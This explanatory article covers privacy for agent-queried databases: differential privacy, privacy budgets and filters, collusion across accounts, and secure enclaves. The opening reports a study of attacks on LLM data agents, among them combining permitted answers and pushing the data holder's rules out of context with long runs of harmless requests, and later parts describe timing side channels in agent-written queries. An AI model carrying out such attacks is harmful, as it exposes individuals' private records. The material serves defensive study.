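*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on six working products, four of them open-source (DeepAnalyze, DataInterpreter, LAMBDA and DB-GPT) and two commercial (Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery agent). In all six, a language model turns requests into database queries and is also supposed to follow the data holder's rules. Two of the 14 kinds of attack combine permitted answers to recover protected records. Wang and colleagues tried each kind 25 times per system and counted any unauthorised effect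 as a success, so an attack could succeed without recovering a complete record.

When the attacker asked the questions one by one, the attack succeeded in 8% to 44% of attempts on the open-source systems, 12% on BigQuery and none on Databricks. When the attacker instead stated a single goal and left the system to plan the queries and combine the answers, the attack succeeded in 20% to 40% of attempts on the open-source systems, 12% on BigQuery and 4% (one attempt) on Databricks. Databricks often cited its policy when it refused an attack. A low success rate does not always mean good protection, because DataInterpreter often failed to connect to the database.

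Some models resisted the attacks better than others, but no model stopped them all. The question-by-question attack succeeded 44% of the time when DB-GPT ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, its original model. The rate fell to 32% with Gemini 3 Flash, 28% with GPT-5.2 and 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In another attack from the same tests, the attacker sends a long series of harmless requests until their results push the data holder's rules out of the model's limited context, then asks for something the model would have refused at the start. This worked in up to 64% of attempts on the open-source systems and 24% on BigQuery, but never on Databricks. A formal auditor such as Audit Expert does not have this weakness because it applies the same test to every query.

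### What reading intent adds

A language model can recognise a private fact that no column contains. Nothing in John's records is labelled "worried about his heart", but a model could infer it from a blood pressure monitor and an insurance claim. A row test on sums would not connect the two. A model can also turn a vague request into a precise query and detect when two differently worded questions are equivalent.

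An honest agent's queries can still reveal an individual's data. An agent studying lengths of stay might have good reasons to ask for a + b, b + c and a + c, and a model that correctly judged it to be honest would allow all three. Anyone who later read the agent's log could then work out Dana's stay.

A model's refusals can also leak information about the data. The agents in Patil and colleagues' tests could read their own tables, so whether they refused could depend on what the tables contained. To avoid this, the hospital would have to keep the records away from the model that decides whether to refuse, as simulatable auditing requires.

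Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control, the only kind of protection in their survey that covers both combined answers and inferences across sessions. It labels each piece of data, carries that label over to anything computed from the data, and blocks results whose labels break the rules. This suits an agent working inside the hospital's boundary. But once an outside requester has two answers, the hospital's software cannot control how the requester combines them.

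For numerical queries, the hospital could use a model and a formal auditor together. The model would translate each request into a precise query and could refuse it without seeing any records. The auditor would then test every query the model allowed, so a requester who got the model to allow a + c would still not get the answer.

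## What does differential privacy guarantee?

Differential privacy adds random noise to every answer so that no answer depends much on any one person's record. If the hospital would be almost as likely to give the same answers with a different diagnosis in Dana's record, nobody can use those answers to learn much about what her record contains, whatever else they know. The hospital therefore doesn't have to guess what the requester already knows, as a query auditor does.

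### The definition

In 2006, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, made this idea precise. Let M be the procedure that computes an answer and adds noise to it. Let D and D′ be two tables that differ in one person's record, and let S be any set of possible answers. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of tables and every S:

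Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one person's record can multiply or divide the probability of any answer by at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. When ε is 0.1, the factor is 1.105. If an answer has a 10% chance of appearing when Dana's record shows the diagnosis, it must have a chance of about 9% to 11% when her record does not. The probabilities come only from the noise, so the hospital does not have to assume anything about its patients or the attacker. A system that always returns the exact count cannot meet this definition, because changing one diagnosis would reduce the probability of that count from 100% to zero.

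The limit on probabilities also limits what an attacker can infer. An attacker who sees an answer should multiply the odds that Dana has the diagnosis by the ratio of that answer's probability if she has it to its probability if she does not. That ratio is at most e^ε. The table gives the highest probability an attacker could reach from a starting probability of 20% or 50%.

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
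|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 times | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 40.5% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 148 times | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.98% | 99.995% |

These figures are for an attacker who already knows every patient's record except Dana's. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) works out this kind of interpretation for the 2020 US census, along with another based on error rates. Suppose an attacker designs a test for the diagnosis that wrongly flags 5% of the people who do not have it. The test can correctly flag at most 5.5% of those who do have it when ε is 0.1, and at most 13.6% when ε is 1.

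There is no agreed method for choosing ε. The draft NIST *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) reports a consensus that values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20. An actual attack may fall well short of the limits in the table, but at ε = 10 the mathematical guarantee alone gives Dana almost no protection.

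### How much noise to add

The noise has to hide the largest difference one person could make to the answer, which Dwork and colleagues call the query's sensitivity. Changing one patient's diagnosis changes the number of patients with a given diagnosis by at most one, so a count has a sensitivity of 1.

The Laplace mechanism draws the noise from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. The probability density of noise y is exp(−|y|/b)/(2b), where the scale b is the sensitivity divided by ε. For a count at ε = 0.1, b is 10. The standard deviation is √2 times b, or about 14.

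Suppose the attacker has the records of the other 999 patients and knows that 212 of them have the diagnosis. The true total is 213 if Dana has it and 212 if she does not. The hospital reports 221, so the noise was 8 if she has it and 9 if she does not. Under this distribution, noise of 8 is e^0.1 times as likely as noise of 9, so an attacker who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that Dana has the diagnosis now puts it at 52.5%. Any report above 213 would have the same effect, and any report below 212 would lower the attacker's estimate to 47.5%.

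The differencing attacker from earlier now learns less, because the count for the other 999 patients has noise too. The difference between the two reported counts has a standard deviation of 20, far larger than a true difference of one.

A researcher can still use the count. Half the time, the reported count will be within 7 of 213, and 95% of the time it will be within 30. If the researcher treats these 1,000 patients as a sample of all such patients, the count already has a standard deviation of about 13 from chance, roughly as much as the noise adds.

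The same noise makes a small count unreliable. Suppose six patients in district 7 take the drug and have the diagnosis. More than half the time, the error will be larger than six, and about 27% of the reported counts will be negative. Admitting more patients elsewhere would not help, because the noise does not depend on the size of the table. Raising ε to 1 would cut the standard deviation to 1.4, but it would also raise the attacker's limit from 52.5% to 73.1%.

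Sums need more noise than counts. If a stay can last anywhere from 0 to 30 nights, one patient can change the total number of nights by 30. At ε = 0.1, the noise then has a scale of 300 and a standard deviation of about 424, which is tolerable if the true total is 6,000. If stays can last a year, the standard deviation is over 5,000 and the answer is useless. The hospital should instead count every stay over 30 nights as 30, although this makes the total too low if many patients stay longer. It has to choose the limit without looking at the longest stay in the table, because otherwise the amount of noise would depend on one patient's record.

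### Reusing answers and asking again

Once the hospital has released a noisy answer, nobody can weaken the guarantee by working on that answer, whether they round it, match it against a public register or have an AI agent study it for a year. This property is called post-processing. It holds because none of these steps uses the records again, so a change in Dana's record can affect the results only through the released answer. The guarantee also covers auxiliary information that does not exist yet, such as a register someone publishes ten years later.

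Post-processing doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but it can make results less accurate. Suppose the hospital replaces every negative count with zero because the number of patients can't be negative. The reported count for a group of six patients will then average about 8.7. Across ten districts with one such group each, the reported counts will add up to about 87 on average, although the true total is 60. Researchers adding up small counts should therefore ask for the negative ones too.

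A new query uses the records again, and its privacy loss adds to the loss from earlier queries. If each of two answers can change the odds by a factor of up to e^0.1, together they can change them by a factor of up to e^0.2. This rule, called basic composition, applies even if the requester chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. It also applies across data holders. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in an updated version of their paper, give the example of two hospitals that treat some of the same people and each publish results with a privacy loss of ε. A patient of both has a total loss of up to 2ε, even if neither hospital knows about the other.

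Without a limit on the total ε, a requester can remove the noise by averaging repeated answers. Suppose an agent asks for the number of diagnoses 10,000 times and the hospital adds fresh noise each time. The average of the answers has a standard deviation of 14 divided by the square root of 10,000, or about 0.14, so rounding it to the nearest whole number gives 213 almost every time. The agent can do the same for the number of diagnoses among everyone except Dana, and the differencing attack works again. Each query had an ε of only 0.1, but the first 10,000 have a total ε of 1,000. That gives practically no protection, because it allows the odds to change by a factor with more than 400 digits.

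The hospital could save its first answer and repeat it, but the agent could word the same query in thousands of ways. A more reliable defence is to set a privacy budget and stop answering when the total privacy loss reaches it. With a budget of 1, the hospital can answer ten queries at 0.1 each. Unlike some of the refusals in the previous section, stopping does not leak anything, because the agent can add up the losses itself and predict when it will happen.

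Composition also explains why small amounts of noise did not stop the earlier reconstruction attacks. Laplace noise as large as Diffix's would have given each of Cohen and Nissim's 3,500 counts an ε of about 0.35, for a total ε of more than 1,200.

A requester can save budget by asking for related counts together. Each patient lives in one district, so moving one patient to another district changes two of the ten district counts by one each. The sensitivity of the whole set is therefore 2, and a noise scale of 20 on every count gives a total ε of 0.1. If the counts were treated as ten unrelated queries, each would get an ε of 0.01 and need a noise scale of 100. More elaborate accounting can fit more queries into the same budget, as the next section explains.

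### Allowing a small chance of failure

Many systems use a looser definition that adds a second number, δ (delta):

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Dwork and colleagues trace this version to a separate paper from 2006. It lets a system use noise drawn from a bell curve, which often gives more accurate results when there are many queries. However, δ allows rare outcomes in which the limit set by ε fails completely.

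Suppose the hospital picks one of its 1,000 patients at random and publishes that patient's whole record. This satisfies the looser definition with an ε of zero and a δ of 1/1,000, because Dana's record affects the output only one time in a thousand. But the hospital still exposes one patient's record every time it does this. To rule this out, δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people.

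A common choice is 0.00001, or one in 100,000. A procedure that published each record with that probability would expose one of the hospital's patients in about 1% of runs. On a table of 100 million people, it would expose about 1,000 in every run.

Near and Darais recommend newer variants of the definition that allow bell-curve noise without this kind of complete failure. Vendors often convert the results back to ε and δ for comparison, which can mislead buyers because the same protection has a smaller ε when δ is larger. In one of the draft's examples, ε is 1.45 if δ is one in 100, and 4.39 if δ is one in 100 billion billion. If a vendor advertises only the 1.45, buyers can't see that it depends on the larger δ.

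### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy does not prevent people from learning facts about groups and applying them to Dana. Dwork and colleagues describe a smoker, Alice, and a study that finds a strong link between smoking and lung disease. Anyone who knows that Alice smokes will now think she is at high risk, and this may harm her. But the study would have found the same link without her record. A method that prevented this kind of inference would also prevent medical research.

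Differential privacy does not protect secrets that are not about one person. If a shop has a million customers and none of them accounts for much of its sales, a differentially private system can report the sales total very accurately. This protects each customer's privacy, but it doesn't help a shop that wants to hide the total from a competitor. Small groups get some protection, but it weakens as the group grows. An ε of 0.1 for one person is 0.5 for a family of five and 10 for a workplace of 100, so the system might well reveal an outbreak at the workplace.

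The data holder also has to decide what counts as one person's data, which Near and Darais call the unit of privacy. In their example, a coffee stand sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. If the system protects each sale separately, it hides whether that customer bought 610 or 611, but an observer may still learn that the customer bought more than 200. Protecting single taxi trips has the same weakness, because repeated trips can reveal where someone lives.

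The hospital would make this mistake if its table had a row for each admission and it calculated the noise as if each row were a different person. If Dana had been admitted 20 times, an ε of 0.1 per row would become an ε of 2 for her, which is a weaker guarantee. To protect whole patients, the hospital could use at most five admissions per patient and multiply the noise on a count of admissions by five. A limit of five per month would protect her less, since she could contribute another five every month.

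Even this choice is difficult for chat logs. A conversation belongs to the person who typed it, but it may also be about a spouse, a patient or a colleague who appears in other people's conversations too. A later section discusses this problem for summaries of private text.

The guarantee covers only the answers to which the hospital adds noise. Any exact tables it has already published are as risky as before. The original records can still leak if someone breaks into the server, and the hospital's staff can still read them.

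Patients who do not trust the hospital could randomise their answers before handing them over. At ε = 0.1, each patient would give their true diagnosis status 52.5% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The hospital could still estimate the total, but with a standard deviation of about 316 instead of 14. Google and Apple have used this approach to collect data from very large numbers of users. According to Near and Darais, Apple's results on emoji use are useful only for the most popular emojis.

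### When the software breaks the guarantee

The proof for the Laplace mechanism assumes that the noise can be any real number, but computers store only a limited set of numbers, with gaps between them. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) found that, as a result, the standard way of generating Laplace noise produces some values but never others close by.

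As a simplified example, suppose a program can generate noise only in multiples of 0.3. If the hospital reports 213.6, the true count could be 213, with noise of 0.6, but not 212, because the program never produces noise of 1.6. An attacker who already knew that the count was either 212 or 213 can now be certain that Dana has the diagnosis, even though the noise is as large as the theory requires. The gaps in real software are far smaller, but they appear in the last digits of the answer, and Mironov needed only a few queries to exploit them. All four general-purpose systems then available to the public were vulnerable.

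*Are We There Yet?* (2021) extends the attack to bell-curve noise. Whole-number noise avoids the gaps, but the paper also describes an attack on programs that use it, based on how long they take to generate the noise.

The sensitivity can be wrong as well. Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022) found that essentially all differential privacy libraries underestimated how much one person could change a sum. In theory, changing one number changes the total by the same amount, but a computer may round after every addition, so the change can also affect the rounding in later additions. The libraries therefore added too little noise. The paper showed that attackers could exploit this in realistic conditions, and proposed fixes.

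In 2011, Haeberlen and colleagues showed that requesters who can submit their own code can also learn about the data from how the code runs, without using its answer. An agent could write a query that pauses for a minute if it finds a 34-year-old dentist from district 7 with the diagnosis. The delay would reveal Dana's diagnosis no matter how much noise the hospital adds to the result. A query could also use extra privacy budget when it finds her, so that the agent can infer her diagnosis from the budget that remains.

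Haeberlen and colleagues built a database called Fuzz to close these channels. Other researchers later got a timing signal out of it by using numbers so close to zero that the processor takes longer to do arithmetic with them. A hospital that runs code written by outside agents therefore needs to control how long every query appears to take. It can avoid much of the problem by offering only a fixed set of counts and sums, but this rules out some analyses the research group would like to do.

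### Checking a claim of differential privacy

The phrase "differentially private" can describe a system with an ε of 0.1 per patient or one with an ε of 20 per admission. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), which NIST published in final form in March 2025, explains how to tell such claims apart. It keeps the draft's list of common mistakes, called "privacy hazards", and its pyramid of things to check. In the draft, ε and the unit of privacy are at the top of the pyramid. The next levels cover the correctness of the algorithms and the accuracy and bias of the results. The lower levels cover side channels (such as timing), security, access control, who has to be trusted and how the organisation collected the data. Each level depends on those beneath it, so a small ε doesn't protect the data if a stranger can log in and copy the table.

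For the hospital, this means asking a vendor at least the following:

- What are ε and δ, and do they cover one query, one day or the whole life of the dataset?
- Does the guarantee protect a patient or a single row?
- Who can see the original records?
- Does the product use a well-tested library, or did the vendor write its own noise generator?

Near and Darais strongly advise against custom code, because flaws are hard to spot and the maintainers of established libraries have already fixed many of them. They also warn that answering queries as they arrive is riskier than publishing a fixed set of results. A statistical office can lock the original data away after publication, but a hospital that serves outside agents has to keep its data online, predict how many queries it will need to answer, and assume that some requesters will look for bugs.

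NIST's guidelines do not specify how much accuracy to give up. Gary Howarth, a NIST scientist on the project, said in the announcement that "you must answer that every time you apply DP to data".

### Agents that answer from company databases

A company may want an agent to read its database and reply in ordinary language, without a separate step that adds noise. The agent's replies are already somewhat random, because a language model usually draws each token (a word or part of a word) by chance. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) works out when this randomness would satisfy the definition of differential privacy.

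A language model gives every possible next token a score, then converts the scores to probabilities using a setting called the temperature, T. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal, so unlikely tokens appear more often. A token's probability is its weight, exp(score/T), divided by the sum of all the tokens' weights. If changing one record in the database changes each score by at most Δ, the weight and the sum each change by at most a factor of e^(Δ/T). The probability therefore changes by at most a factor of e^(2Δ/T), which makes each token differentially private with an ε of 2Δ/T. By basic composition, a reply of L tokens has an ε of at most 2ΔL/T.

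The proof is correct, but the strength of the guarantee depends on Δ, which Yang and Zhu assume and do not measure. Even a small Δ gives a weak guarantee for a reply of normal length. If Δ and the temperature are both 1, a reply of 100 tokens has an ε of up to 200. Lowering that limit to 1 would require a Δ of 0.005, so no record could noticeably affect any token. But when an agent looks up Dana's record to answer a question about her, its score for "yes" should depend heavily on what the record contains.

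The result also assumes that every token has some chance of appearing. Many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling. If this makes a token possible with Dana's record but impossible without it, no finite ε applies, as with the gaps in Mironov's noise.

Yang and Zhu gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, a list of cybersecurity incidents and asked for the most frequent type of attack, then repeated this with one record changed. They drew 250 replies of two, five and ten tokens each, at temperatures from 0.1 to 2. The replies from the two lists generally became harder to tell apart as the temperature rose. This only illustrates the guarantee, because the definition covers every possible pair of databases and every prompt, and the experiment tested one pair with one question. The experiment also measured usefulness by the model's own scores, not by whether the model named the right attack,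 so it cannot show how many correct answers a company would lose by raising the temperature.

A company that wants a firm guarantee can add noise to the database's answers before the agent sees them. The agent asks for counts and sums, a differentially private system answers within a fixed privacy budget, and the agent writes its reply from those answers alone. Differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, so the guarantee also covers the reply, whatever its length or sampling temperature. The agent can no longer look up Dana, but it can still tell the research group whether patients on the drug stay longer.

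## What happens to a privacy budget when many agents ask?

A research group that meets to discuss every result might take months to use the ten queries in the hospital's privacy budget. An agent could use them in a minute, because it can send a new query as soon as it has read the last answer. It can also work day and night, and whoever runs it may be able to open a hundred accounts.

Even one agent doing honest work can reach a disclosure limit. *PlanTwin* (2026) tests a gatekeeper that limits what an agent's cloud planning model learns about a user's files and databases. The gatekeeper gives each object a disclosure budget, which is simpler than a differential privacy budget, and withholds details once the agent has used it up. When one agent worked through 58 tasks in a row, the quality score for its plans fell by only 0.8% overall. On coding tasks, which repeatedly used the same objects,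 the score fell from 0.753 to 0.520.

### Why a hundred queries cost less than their sum

Suppose a requester opens 100 accounts and the hospital allows each account one query at an ε of 0.1. By basic composition, the 100 queries together have a privacy loss of 10, which leaves Dana almost no protection.

This total assumes that every answer points the attacker in the same direction. In practice, the noise makes some answers suggest that Dana has the diagnosis and others suggest that she does not, so much of the evidence cancels out. A theorem from 2010, called advanced composition, takes this into account. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, give it in this form for k queries with the same ε:

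total ε = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ′))

The first term covers the small amount that each answer reveals on average, and it grows in proportion to the number of queries. The second term covers the chance that the answers reveal more than average, and grows only with the square root of that number. The data holder chooses δ′, the small probability that the loss exceeds the total. With 100 queries at 0.1 each and a δ′ of 0.00001, the terms are 1.05 and 4.80, so the total is about 5.9 instead of 10. The attacker can then multiply the odds that Dana has the diagnosis by up to about 350, which is still weak protection.

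For fewer than 29 such queries, the formula gives a higher total than simple addition. Both limits are valid, so the hospital can use the lower one.

The saving also allows more accurate answers. If 100 counts share a total ε of 1, basic composition allows each an ε of 0.01, which means noise with a standard deviation of 141. Advanced composition allows each about 0.02, which halves the standard deviation to 71, but that is still too much noise for a count of 213.

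### When the agent sets its own epsilons

Advanced composition lets an agent choose each query after seeing the earlier answers, but the agent has to fix the number of queries and the ε of each one before it starts. This is a poor way to do research. An agent studying 20 drugs would do better to look roughly at all of them, then use most of its budget on the one that seems associated with longer stays.

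Rogers and colleagues proved that simple addition still gives a valid bound if the agent chooses its epsilons as it goes, but putting the epsilons used so far into the advanced formula does not. The formula limits the effect of luck after a number of queries fixed in advance, so an agent that can stop at any time can keep asking until a lucky run of answers has revealed more than usual, then stop.

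Rogers and colleagues defined two tools for this situation. A privacy filter starts with a total budget, checks each query before the hospital answers it, and cuts off access before the total loss can exceed the budget. A privacy odometer has no budget and instead gives a running upper limit on the loss so far, which must hold at whatever point the agent stops. This is harder, and they proved that an odometer must sometimes give a slightly higher limit than advanced composition would, while a filter can avoid this increase.

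Their own filter was valid but required a larger budget than necessary. Its formula, restated in *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026), requires a budget of about 8 for the 100 queries. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) gives a filter that requires much less. It squares each query's ε, adds the squares to get a total V, and stops before √(2V ln(1/δ)) + V/2 exceeds the budget. For 100 queries at ε = 0.1, V is 1 and the required budget is 5.3.

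| Accounting rule | Can the agent choose its epsilons as it goes? | Total ε for 100 queries at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | Yes | 10 |
| Advanced composition, as above | No | 5.9 |
| Filter of Rogers and colleagues | Yes | 8.0 |
| Filter of Whitehouse and colleagues | Yes | 5.3 |

The last figure is lower than 5.9 only because the older formula has a looser first term. A tighter version of advanced composition also gives 5.3, so giving an agent flexibility barely raises the figure if the hospital sets the total budget first.

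### When flexibility costs extra

A single ε is a crude summary of what a query reveals. A more exact method records how often an attacker could detect Dana's diagnosis at each false-alarm rate. For a series of queries with fixed privacy guarantees, this method gives the tightest possible bound on the total privacy loss, so an obvious idea is to build a filter from it.

*f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026) and *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) independently proved that this filter can let an agent exceed the budget. Suppose an agent can choose between two queries. One reveals more to an attacker who can tolerate few false alarms, and the other reveals more to an attacker who can tolerate many. Either query would fit the budget if the agent had chosen it in advance. But the agent chooses after seeing an earlier answer,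 so it can pick whichever query best complements the evidence it already has. The filter checks only the query the agent picked, so it doesn't account for what the agent gains from having the choice.

Tran and colleagues show that this can happen with a standard method for training machine learning models privately. It cannot happen when one query reveals at least as much as the other at every false-alarm rate, as with bell-curve noise of different sizes. Simple addition also stays valid for ordinary ε and, according to *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Renyi Filter* (2020), for Rényi differential privacy, a newer variant of the definition.

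Regehr and colleagues prove that, for most common kinds of query, the exact filter's true loss exceeds the budget by a factor that grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of queries. They also offer a safe alternative, which finds the largest remaining budget after each query that, combined with that query, still fits within the old budget. When queries are small compared with the budget, this alternative allows about 57% more of them than an earlier filter based on bell-curve noise.

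Taylor and colleagues try to save budget in another way, by deducting what the answers actually revealed instead of the most they could have revealed. Suppose each answer has a one in 100,000 chance of exposing Dana's record and is otherwise blank. A careless filter would deduct nothing for a blank answer and allow another query, so an agent that kept asking would eventually get the record. Their filter avoids this by setting a maximum number of queries and accepting or rejecting the next one without using the latest answer.

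### Many accounts, one requester

This accounting doesn't help if the hospital runs a separate filter for each account and one party controls all the accounts, which security researchers call Sybil accounts. Burnat (2026) works out how much such a party can learn from a shared retrieval system in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*. In this system, an AI service searches a company's documents and passes the most relevant ones to a language model. The service adds bell-curve noise to the relevance scores before it picks the documents, and gives each account its own ε.

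If k accounts send n queries each and share the answers, they learn as much as one account with kn queries. The noise that keeps each account within its ε is calculated by treating privacy loss as proportional to the square root of the number of queries, so the group's loss is √k times that of one account. With an ε of 1 per account, ten accounts reach about 3.16 and fifty reach about 7.07. Burnat's full bound has a second term that raises these limits to about 3.9 and 10.7.

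By the square-root rule, the 100 hospital accounts would have a total loss of about 1, not 5.9. The two results are consistent because Burnat's ε for each account already includes the allowance for bad luck, a factor of 4.8 when δ is 0.00001. The hospital's accounts start from a guarantee with no δ, and the allowance is included only when they combine their answers.

The result assumes that the service draws fresh noise for every query and that all accounts can search the same documents. It covers which documents the service retrieves, but not what the language model writes about them.

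Burnat proposes that services publish the ε that applies to groups of up to a stated size and let an outside auditor check it. The auditor would have to estimate how many accounts are working together. Burnat concedes that accounts could defeat this estimate by deliberately varying their behaviour.

### Why separate budgets fail even without collusion

A hospital that trusts its research groups not to share answers might still give each group its own budget. Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Big Bird* that one requester can then learn more than its budget should allow, even if nobody colludes. They studied a draft web standard from W3C that lets browsers help advertisers measure sales without tracking people. Each browser keeps a separate budget for each advertiser, but the proofs apply to any system with several requesters.

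Old answers can influence new data. Suppose a hospital changes how it prescribes a drug because of one group's noisy results. The records of later patients will reflect those results, so a second group that studies them can learn something about the earlier patients without this counting against its own budget. In the worst case, the extra privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of other requesters.

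The hospital creates another problem if it adds a shared limit as a safeguard. Suppose many groups each ask for a noisy count of diagnoses, and send a follow-up query that uses much more of the privacy budget only if the count is high. If the true count is high, more groups will follow up, and the shared budget will probably run out. A newcomer whose first query is refused can then infer that the count was high, without receiving any answer. As with query auditing, the refusal leaks information, because an agent that doesn't know how much of the shared budget others have used can't predict when it will run out. The proof of this leak requires at least 18 other requesters if each has a budget of 1.

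Separate budgets would work if no requester's results affected another's data and no shared limit ever blocked a query, but Tholoniat and colleagues consider these conditions almost certainly unattainable. They recommend basing the privacy guarantee on the shared budget, which covers everything that all the requesters learn together, including what they learn from refusals.

### Using up everybody else's budget

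A shared budget also lets one hostile requester shut out all the others. A drug company that disliked the research group's study could use up the hospital's whole budget of 1 by sending ten pointless queries.

On the web, an attacker can do this with little effort. A malicious site could redirect each visitor through a series of domains it owns, each posing as an advertiser and spending its own allowance. If the browser allows a budget of 1 per advertiser and 8 in total, eight domains can use up a visitor's budget in one visit. Honest advertisers would then receive empty reports about that person.

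Big Bird, a system by Tholoniat and colleagues, defends the budget by relying on the fact that an honest measurement involves a real person who sees an advert on one site and later buys something on another. It sets a quota for each site that shows adverts and each site that sells things, and allows only two or three new sites to use the budget after each click or similar action. An attacker therefore needs many actions by real people as well as many domains. A limit on the number of requests would be a poor defence because many honest requests reveal nothing and use no budget, and a limit on budget use per hour would only slow an attacker down.

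They tested this on advertising data from the company Criteo, covering 1.4 million devices. The simulated attacker controlled 25 domains and received the traffic of the ten busiest sites. The table shows the median error in honest advertisers' measurements.

| Design | Limits the total loss to all requesters? | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets only | No | 5.2% | 5.2% |
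| Shared budget without quotas | Yes | 5.2% | 48.5% |
| Shared budget with Big Bird | Yes | 5.2% | 5.5% |

The quotas have to be the right size. When the quota for sites that show adverts was a quarter of the recommended size, the error rose to 14.0% even without an attack. An attacker who knew exactly how much of every quota remained on every device could push the error to 28.6%. Allowing only one new site per action kept the error to 10% or less, but left less room for ordinary redirects.

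The draft standard now includes Big Bird's method. A hospital could not copy it directly, because an agent's queries do not come with clicks from real people. The hospital would need to tie its quotas to something else that is hard to fake, such as a verified institution or a project that an ethics committee has approved.

### How large is the budget, and does it renew?

Theorems can show how to stay within a privacy budget, but not how large it should be. Tholoniat and colleagues base the size on demand. They allow each advertiser an ε of 1, then estimate how much honest advertisers would use on a typical device in a day. The total budget would be 2 for the median device, 8 for the 85th percentile, and 32 for the 99th. They chose 8, which allows the odds to change by a factor of almost 3,000. Basing the budget on demand keeps the measurements useful, but it doesn't show that an ε of 8 is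 safe.

The draft standard, W3C's *Attribution Level 1*, lets browser makers choose the numbers. It treats per-site budgets as the main protection and describes the shared limits as "primarily useful as a means of protecting against abuse". However, the proof shows that only a shared budget gives a sound guarantee, and the draft also acknowledges this limitation.

A data holder can make a budget last longer by reusing noisy answers, since this uses no more of the budget. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) tests this on the health data of 200 people, with agents that need figures calculated from a few basic measurements. Adding fresh noise to the measurements each time gave an average error of 20.3% at an ε of 0.1. Using the whole budget on them once, then calculating everything from those noisy values, reduced the error to 7.8%. The hospital could similarly publish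 one set of noisy tables for all agents to use, but the agents could only answer questions that the tables cover.

The hospital also has to decide whether the budget ever renews. Under the draft standard, each period's data has its own budget, which never refills, so new queries depend on new data. The hospital could set a separate budget for each year's admissions, but the privacy losses would add up for a patient who comes back every year. Burnat's model renews each account's budget at regular intervals, even if the documents stay the same. If the hospital renewed a budget of 1 every month for the same records, the total after a year would be 12, and Dana's diagnosis would be just as sensitive in December as in January. If it never renewed the budget, it would have to turn away any research group that arrived after the budget was spent, even one with a more important question.

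## What do secure enclaves protect?

A privacy budget limits what the research group can learn from the hospital's answers, but not what the company running the computers can see. If the hospital rents servers from a cloud company, that company's administrators can normally read whatever is in the servers' memory, including Dana's record. Ordinary encryption protects records on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor usually has to decrypt data before a program can use it, and the decrypted data is then in memory, where the administrators can read it.

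A secure enclave closes this gap by keeping the data encrypted in memory and decrypting it only inside the processor. The industry calls this confidential computing. Schneier (2025) describes it in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. The cloud company still runs the chip, but the hospital relies on a manufacturer such as Intel or AMD to keep the cloud company from seeing the data.

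### One run from start to finish

Suppose the hospital and the research group agree on a program that compares the stays of patients who take the drug with the stays of those who do not. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for running language models in enclaves, and the same steps work for this program:

1. The processor sets aside memory for the enclave and encrypts it. The cloud company's software cannot read this memory, not even the hypervisor, which divides one server among many customers. The processor also disables debugging tools.
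2. As the program loads, the hardware measures it by calculating a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware puts the fingerprint and the public key into an attestation document and signs it.
4. The hospital checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the fingerprint matches the program it approved, and that the document is recent.
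5. The hospital encrypts the key to its records with the enclave's public key and sends it over. Only that enclave can open it.
6. The program decrypts the records inside the enclave and makes the comparison.
7. The program encrypts the result for the research group and sends it out.

The cloud company handles only encrypted data. If it changes a line of the program, the fingerprint no longer matches and the hospital withholds its key. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of check in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They changed a line of an attested program ten times, a byte of the attestation document 100 times and the program's response 100 times, and verification caught every change. Altered responses were detectable because the program added a hash of its input and output to the document before the hardware signed it.

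A vendor can use a real enclave and still leave data exposed. Some services decrypt incoming data when it reaches the provider's systems, before passing it to the enclave, so the provider can read it. The decryption key is another weak point. If the hospital keeps it in the cloud company's key service, with a rule that only the approved enclave may use it, anyone who takes over the hospital's account can edit the rule. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this risk for the weights of AI models (the numbers a model learns in training), but it applies equally to patient records. The hospital could run its own key server, but it would then have to secure that server and check attestation documents correctly.

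Someone also has to read the program's source code, because a fingerprint identifies a file without showing what the file does. The hospital therefore needs the source code and a way to confirm that the file was compiled from it. The most direct way is a reproducible build, in which the hospital compiles the source itself and gets an identical file. If only the research group compiles it, the hospital cannot rule out that someone first added a line that sends the records elsewhere.

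### Processors, virtual machines and GPUs

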